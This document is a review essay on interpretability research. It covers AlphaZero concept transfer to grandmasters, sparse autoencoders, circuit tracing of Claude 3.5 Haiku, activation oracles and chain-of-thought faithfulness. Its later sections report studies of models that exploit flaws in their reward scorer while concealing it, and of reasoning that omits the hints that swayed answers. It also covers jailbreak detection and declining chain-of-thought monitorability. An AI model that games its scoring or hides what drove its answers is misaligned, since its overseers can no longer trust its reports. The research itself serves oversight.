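AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. Because AlphaZero had never seen a human game, this is some of the best evidence for natural abstraction, although humans invented the rules of chess.

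Predicting a concept from AlphaZero's activity doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for whether a pattern of activity represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the network treat one case as another by altering the pattern. Successful prediction shows only that the pattern passes the first test. The method also requires labelled examples, so it can find only concepts that people already have.

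Go players had already learned a lot by watching programs play, but when Filan wrote his review, he knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking inside one. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to gain new chess knowledge in this way in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, and the team compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected. For each position, they looked for a *concept vector*, a list of weights for the units in one layer of the network that gives the chosen continuation a higher score than the rejected ones.

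Suppose a layer had three units, with activity of 5, 2 and 1 in the preferred line and 3, 2 and 4 in the rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 3, so the concept would be whatever the first unit detects. Some concepts instead score lower in the preferred line, because the plan avoids something. One of the real layers has 16,384 units, and the team required the scores to differ in the right direction at every step of the line and against several rejected lines. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they chose one that used as few units as possible.

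Most of the vectors this produced were useless or already familiar, so the team applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
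- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in games by human grandmasters. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

### Four grandmasters

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player. They first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept. Then they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

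| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one position, most players would continue the attack on a weakened king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. In another, it attacks with a bishop, provokes a pawn move, and retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it immediately. The pawn move weakens the enemy king just enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. The grandmasters called such ideas clever but "not natural".

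This is good evidence that people can grasp some machine-only concepts, but the experiment is too small to establish much more. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole positions, and they rose for eight concepts and fell for two, for a total gain of 11, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests.

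The cause of the gain is also unclear. The new positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second explanation but think it less likely because such players already look for unusual ideas all the time. For the artificial student, they had addressed the same problem by comparing it with a student trained on random positions. A similar comparison group of grandmasters, who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, would have helped a great deal, but few players at world-champion level are available to recruit.

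The 13 concepts were selected partly because a network could learn them from a small set of examples, so the grandmasters' success on eight of them doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The method also finds only concepts that a weighted sum of units can represent. Any alien concepts might be among those the search missed or the first filter removed. And the students were the best players in the world, so a concept they can learn may still be too hard for other people.

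### Using a concept and saying what it is

The grandmasters' scores measured how often they chose AlphaZero's move, not whether they could explain what they had learned. Even Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and they warn that any such label oversimplifies. They also mapped how the new concepts relate to known ones, such as control of space, which gives some idea of what a concept involves but doesn't define it.

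Each move is much easier to explain than the concept. We can explain the bishop's detour in ordinary chess terms: it provokes a weakness, and without that weakness the queen sacrifice would lose. But nobody could state clearly what this position has in common with the others that the same vector picked out. The vector may represent a real idea that still has no name, or it may combine several familiar ideas that don't belong together. A grandmaster could improve in either case, so we can't tell from the scores which it is.

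Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle doesn't specify whether a "human-understandable" concept is one people can use or one they can state. The optimist's claim is much easier to defend if use is enough. A grandmaster who has absorbed AlphaZero's idea can anticipate its moves, which is valuable to anyone who has to work with the program or supervise it. But if the grandmaster can't say what the idea is, part of the network's skill has only been copied into a person. The grandmaster is then like a child who can balance a block but can't explain how, though children often find the words later and grandmasters might too.

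Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. Chess players, for example, use *zugzwang* for a position in which a player would be fine if they could pass, but every legal move makes things worse. That definition is short because it uses only ideas that any player already has. If a concept can't be defined with familiar ideas, people have to learn it from examples, and its name means nothing to those who haven't. A bank could name a pattern that its system finds in loan applications and train its staff to recognise it, but a refused applicant who heard only the name still wouldn't understand the pattern.

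## What researchers have explained inside language models

Researchers studying AlphaZero knew which chess moves they wanted to explain, but a language model can respond to almost any text, and nobody has a list of the concepts it uses or what it does with them. Researchers have traced how a commercial model arrives at particular words, and they have explained a few behaviours of much smaller models down to single weights. Without a full list of what a large model contains, they can't tell how much of it they have explained.

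### More features than neurons

Most neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret one at a time. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is then a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features.

For example, two neurons can represent three features. We can write their activity as a pair of numbers and let feature A be the pattern (1, 0), feature B (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a feature is present, we multiply the activity by the feature's pattern, number by number, and add the results:

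| Features present | Activity | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore negative readings, we correctly find only A when A is present alone, and we find both A and B at half strength when those two are present. When all three are present, their patterns cancel out and we find nothing. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This condition is plausible for language, since most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences.

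A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It turns the model's activity, x, into a long list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the activity by adding up the features' patterns, each multiplied by its strength. If x̂ is the rebuilt activity, training minimises

(distance between x and x̂)² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part penalises errors, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or have another language model do this.

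*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for genres of music that express discontent. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3%.

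The training doesn't guarantee that these are the features the model uses. Suppose B and C in the example often occur together. Their patterns add up to (−1, 0), which an autoencoder with room for a fourth feature can rebuild from one feature with a strength of 1, instead of from B and C with a total strength of 2. Both versions are exact, but the single feature has the smaller penalty, so training favours it even though the model doesn't have that feature.

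### One prompt, step by step

To explain an answer, researchers also have to know how the features affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

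The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, has five steps:

1. **Build a replacement.** A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks of neurons that process the information at each word. The researchers train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the blocks of neurons using features. The one for Haiku had 30 million.
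2. **Correct it for this prompt.** The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add an *error node* wherever it differs from the real model. They also copy the attention patterns from the real model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output.
3. **Measure the influences.** A feature's contribution to a later feature is its activity times the weight that connects them. If the activity is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the contribution is 2. All these contributions together make up the *attribution graph*.
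4. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers remove those that matter least to the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. **Group and label.** The researchers combine similar features by hand, such as several that relate to Texas.

In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route and a shortcut operate at the same time.

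Up to this point, the graph is only a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity inside Haiku itself:

| Change inside the model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The features for naming a capital weakened, but "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gave an answer that wasn't a capital |
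| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most convincing. If the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, replacing Texas with California might have spoiled the answer, but it wouldn't have changed it to the capital of California. The explanation is causal and short enough for anyone to follow.

More surprisingly, the method also produced evidence that the model can choose a rhyme before it starts writing the line. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing them there could change the final word, but making the same change elsewhere had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have chosen the rhyme later, or the transcoder may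 have missed the features.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, and they say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph explains only one *token* (a word or part of a word).

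One large gap is that the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature that was active on the text after "(B)", but leaves out the key step, how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

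Error nodes also kept the researchers from tracing one refusal to its source. The model had refused a scrambled-spelling request for malicious software, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder is likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs like this one, which are often the ones a safety team most wants to understand.

The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can be just as important. Haiku seems to have "can't answer" features that are active by default and that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain why it made up an answer, researchers have to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

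Adding more features to a transcoder reduces its errors but makes the features narrower, so researchers have to do more grouping by hand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

The paper measures some of these gaps for a small 18-layer test model. The replacement without error nodes chose the same next token as the model on 50% of prompts, excluding very easy ones. The graphs scored 0.61 out of 1 on a strict measure of how much of the path from prompt to answer runs through features instead of error nodes, and 0.80 on a measure that gives partial credit. These scores come closest to measuring coverage here, but they measure how well the features account for the model's activity, not how well people understand the features.

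Pruning a graph to make it readable lowers the partial-credit score further. This is what happened in one example:

| Nodes kept | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could keep track of 27 groups of words and ideas, but a description using only those groups leaves out over 40% of what produced a single token, which partly supports the compression argument.

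Even a replacement that matches the model's activity may produce that activity in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the replacement and in the model, then compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses to test in the model itself.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

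If features reveal what a model has learned, a network that has learned nothing shouldn't have similar ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models.

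Researchers scored features from trained and random networks with a common automated method. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. It then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in new passages are the ones that activate the feature. The more accurate its judgments, the more interpretable the feature is rated. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

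A likely reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. A feature that responds to the word "dog" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. The researchers did find that trained networks differed in one way: features in their later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests they were more abstract. In random networks, those features mostly responded to only one or a few words. So autoencoders seem to pick up something the model has learned, but the standard score doesn't measure it.

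In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into activity across 100 units, with about 20 features present at a time and some features appearing much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. This supports Olah's worry about rare features that researchers can't pick out.

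The same group then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder random. These scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to a model's answers.

"Random" is a little misleading for one of the designs, in which training could adjust each pattern as long as its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. At that limit, a pattern can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so training can still change it substantially. But the comparison shows that good scores can't establish that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

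These results are a good reason to doubt that finding 30 million features means understanding 30 million concepts. They weaken the Dallas explanation less, because several linked predictions based on it came true in the real model. But the partly random autoencoders also did well at changing answers, so a single successful change is weak evidence that a feature comes from the model itself.

### A test against simpler methods

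In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical test of sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the autoencoders find a model's real concepts, they should be useful for some task. The team tried using them to detect harmful requests to a version of Google's Gemma model, including requests disguised by *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

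The competing method was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's raw activity with weights learned from labelled examples. The team trained both methods on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. The linear probe was almost perfect on the test requests, with an AUC over 0.999. A detector using the best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones.

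The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. It scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activity for familiar requests, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower for new ones. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information that mattered for new requests.

Features did help the team find a flaw in its data. At first, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have identified them by their question marks. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too, and that adding autoencoders to a set of simple methods didn't consistently improve the results.

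As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, finding information in a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it, so the probe's success doesn't make it a better explanation. The model might also represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't have a single feature for it. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the probe. So the experiment is good evidence about which tool to use for monitoring, but much weaker evidence about whether people can explain language models.

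### Training models to be easier to read

Researchers can also train a model to be less tangled in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

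The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. A model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity, but it did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

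One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this explanation shows why attention goes where it does.

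Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or, for a list inside another list, with two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on them. The explanation had revealed an error in models that the researchers hadn't examined, which is strong evidence that it was right.

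This approach considerably reduces capability. If the total number of weights stays the same, a sparser model is easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. A bigger model with the same number of nonzero weights is better in both respects. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call their models "extremely inefficient" to train and use, and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

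*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes the idea further by trying to explain single weights. This worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, and for far fewer in ordinary ones. So some of the opacity of ordinary models comes from how people train them rather than from the task they learn. That is a reason for optimism, but sparse models are also less capable, as Wolfram would expect.

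Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between the two models' activity, so that researchers could use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. This would avoid the loss of capability, but the results are preliminary, and researchers would again have to show that the sparse model works in the same way as the ordinary one.

### Asking a second model

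Researchers can train a language model to describe another model's activity in words, instead of tracing circuits. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) calls the trained model an *activation oracle*. The oracle receives the activity as part of its input, along with a question such as "What is the model's goal?" It learns from conversations about activity, from classification tasks, and from predicting the text before or after the activity.

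Researchers can check an oracle's answers by asking about something they planted in a model, since they already know the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues used a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. In their main illustration, the oracle receives the model's activity and names both the secret word and the aim of the game.

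It is much harder to check how the oracle got the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may use the activity to reconstruct the text the model was reading, and then answer from the text alone. Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan application and someone asks an oracle why. The oracle could reconstruct the application and cite the applicant's large debts, because debt is a common reason for refusing a loan. That answer would be plausible even if the applicant's address had caused the refusal. The oracle would then resemble Norvig's explaining system, except that it has access to the first system's internals. The Taboo test reduces the problem because the word never appears in the text, but an oracle that guesses well could still work it out from the hints.

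A better test would use two models that are given the same text and produce the same answer for different known reasons. An oracle that only reconstructed the text would give the same explanation for both. Researchers could also suppress the cause given in the oracle's explanation and see whether the answer changes, as they did with "Texas".

*Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests training the oracle on better conversations and giving it activity from several layers and words at once. The paper predicts that these changes will solve only part of the problem. An oracle is itself an opaque learned system, but people can still use it if they can check its answers independently.

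### Amodei, his critics and a more modest aim

Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI models that would reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive. In April 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within 5–10 years. He worried this might be too late, because he thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

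Some evidence supports him. Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw and asked several teams to find it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Lindsey and colleagues later examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. A feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 messages when they removed the conversation format. One way the model exploited the scoring program was to add an unrequested rhyme. When the researchers suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability of such a rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%.

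But they already knew about the hidden goal, and finding one that nobody planted is harder. None of the methods here comes close to reliably detecting most problems in a large model, so the 2027 goal looks very ambitious. Meeting it wouldn't require a full explanation, though, since linear probes might catch many problems without explaining them.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott take nearly the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They also doubt that a paragraph could explain a model that takes up terabytes, since the model could then have been much simpler. They call the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent".

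The point about terabytes repeats the compression argument, and the clock-arithmetic network showed that a model's size is a poor guide to how much there is to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that short explanations lose the unusual cases, where the dangers often are. The refusal hidden behind error nodes was such a case, and in the test on artificial data, autoencoders missed nearly all the rare features.

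Google DeepMind's results support the doubts in the article about practical benefits. But calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh if we count explanations as returns. In both the Dallas and bracket experiments, researchers correctly predicted a model's behaviour, and the bracket experiment came after the article.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers can detect these patterns and strengthen or suppress them, for example to make a model more honest. The success of linear probes suggests that this is a sensible way to monitor and control models. Researchers still need explanations, though, because they have to know whether a pattern that usually accompanies honesty will also do so in a new situation.

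Neel Nanda, whose group explained the clock-arithmetic network, has moved to a position between these two. He used to believe that interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful AI highly reliable, and even the only one. In the Google DeepMind report, which he co-wrote, Smith and colleagues say that current autoencoders are far from capturing a model's true concepts and that it isn't clear such concepts exist. They therefore decided to put less work into autoencoders. They want tools that give an imperfect but useful understanding, for example of whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, and they want researchers to compare such tools with simple alternatives.

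This position fits the evidence best. Researchers have so far only partly explained particular behaviours, which they have mostly had to choose carefully. But the success of Nanda's approach wouldn't refute the skeptic's claim about whole systems, because a tool could be very useful for catching dangerous behaviour even if most of the model remained unexplained.

### Whether explanations are keeping pace

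There is no common measure for comparing progress in explaining models with progress in making them more capable. The figure of a quarter is a single estimate that the method's developers made for one small commercial model from 2024. The most complete explanations cover models with at most tens of millions of nonzero weights. Meanwhile, OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could complete without help doubled between March and October 2026.

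Explanations are therefore probably falling behind because models produce so much output to explain. The strangeness of their concepts has little to do with it. An attribution graph explains one token, which was enough for the Dallas answer. An agent that works for several hours may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, and its reason for a decision may be spread over many of them. To explain that decision, researchers would have to automate most of the work they now do by hand, then summarise a huge number of graphs without losing the few that matter.

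The trend would be easier to judge if researchers applied the same test to each new model. They could choose prompts at random, use an explanation to predict how particular internal changes would affect the answers, and report the share of predictions that were correct. The trend in that share would test the weak form of explanatory optimism, which a single estimate from 2025 can't do.

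## How accurately language models report their own reasoning

An AI agent that works for hours can write a running account of what it is doing, and a user can ask any language model why it gave an answer. If these self-reports were faithful, people could rely on them instead of tracing every token through a model's internals.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues compared one self-report with an attribution graph. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

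The graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer: features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The self-report is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but neither route carries a 1. A pruned graph leaves out a lot, so it can't completely rule out carrying. However, the researchers traced the "95" in the conversation where the model explained itself, and found the same features. They also tested the last-digit rule in certain journal citations, where the feature for 6 + 9 is active when the model completes the year. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the year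 from 1995 to 1998.

Other models don't seem to add as schoolchildren do either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. They propose that the models add using a version of the clock method that Nanda's group found in a much smaller network.

Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku describes a different method from the one it uses because it learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, by imitating explanations in its training text. Its report that it carried the 1 is also what Nisbett and Wilson would predict from someone with no access to their own reasoning, since anyone would guess the same about a stranger who had added 36 and 59.

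*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes two views of what people do when they explain themselves. On the first, people report *observations*. For example, someone notices that she doesn't know enough to be confident, lowers her confidence for that reason, and can then say so. On the second, people report *inferences*, or "stories", by looking at what they did and working backwards to what could have caused it. Haiku's account of how it added looks like this second kind of report.

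Johnson and colleagues expect AI systems to become more explainable if they get better at *metacognition*, which means monitoring and managing their own thinking. They expect this whether the systems' reports about their reasoning are observations or inferences. That makes sense if the reports are observations, but if they are inferences, better metacognition might make them more plausible without making them more accurate.

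### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own answer can never be a real explanation:

1. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model simply runs again and predicts more words.
2. A real explanation would have to draw on what produced the answer, such as the training data, the weights or the internal activity.
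3. The model has no access to this information when it writes the explanation.
4. So the explanation can't reflect how the model produced the answer.

Sarkar calls these statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they supposedly describe. He thinks this is true even when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt.

Step 3 is too strong. Through attention, a transformer can use what it computed at earlier words as well as the words themselves, so some of the activity that led to "95" is still available when the model explains its answer. This access is only partial. Each layer can retrieve only what earlier layers produced, so the model can't simply replay the whole calculation. A report can also be true without any such access, as when an expert recites a rule from a manual and does follow it.

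A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Ordinary training rewards a model for writing explanations like the ones people write, without checking them against what the model did. So we have no reason to assume that a self-report is faithful, but it might be, and researchers can test whether it is.

Sarkar's main example is about a different kind of mistake. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. This is a good reason not to trust a chatbot's assurances, but the lawyers had asked about legal databases, not about how the model produced its answer.

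His practical advice doesn't depend on the argument. He wants chatbots to tell users that they can't explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer. In the loan case, the bank's chatbot would give the applicant a justification and label it as one. He is less careful about web citations, which he counts as true explanations, because a citation can support an answer even if the model didn't use it to reach that answer.

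### Planting a hint

A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes as working before its answer. It has an advantage over an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the text to reach the answer. To test whether it is faithful, researchers often plant a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks it is B.
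3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so length isn't a sign of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also found that when further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

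Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did, so a low rate doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of scale.

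Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user, but only 35.5% of the "consistency" hints. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that usually discloses one kind of influence may therefore fail to disclose another.

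These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more than by chance (0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So small differences between models mean little, although the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the choice of method.

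Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

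*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's calculation is spread over a huge number of units, so any description in words must leave something out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

In tests of three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots in these failures changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The text had therefore helped to produce those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

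But a chain of thought can help produce an answer and still omit what led the model to that reasoning. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours B, writes an argument for B, and then answers B. The argument is a real cause of the answer, since the model might have answered differently without it. But a reader will think the argument settled the question, when the professor's opinion did. The test keeps only cases where the hint changed the answer, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint leaves out the fact the reader most needs.

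Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question 128 times to estimate how often at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. With 16 attempts, the estimate reached nearly 90% for Google's Gemma when the hint came from a professor, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts barely raised the rate for any of the models.

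The figure of 90% sounds better than it is. If a model mentions the hint with probability *p* on each attempt, then

probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If each chain of thought independently has only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 89%. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's claim that the model is *able* to mention the professor, but a user normally reads only one chain of thought.

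A supervisor doesn't always need a complete account of a model's reasoning. If an agent plans to cheat on a task and writes down the plan, the supervisor can stop it even if the text leaves out a lot. Researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that people can detect behaviour they care about from its reasoning. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that chains of thought can be very useful for monitoring even when they aren't strictly faithful. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable, so developers can't assume that chains of thought will stay useful.

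### Another model as the observer

A model might report its reasoning accurately because it has privileged access to it, or because it is good at guessing how models like itself behave. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed a test much like Morris and colleagues' study of renters:

1. They choose random weights for the attributes of some options. In an invented example, a home buyer might care a great deal about ceiling height and slightly prefer noisy streets.
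2. They train a model on many choices that follow these weights, without ever showing it the weights.
3. They estimate from the model's own new choices how far it has adopted them.
4. They ask the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute, and compare its answer with the estimate.

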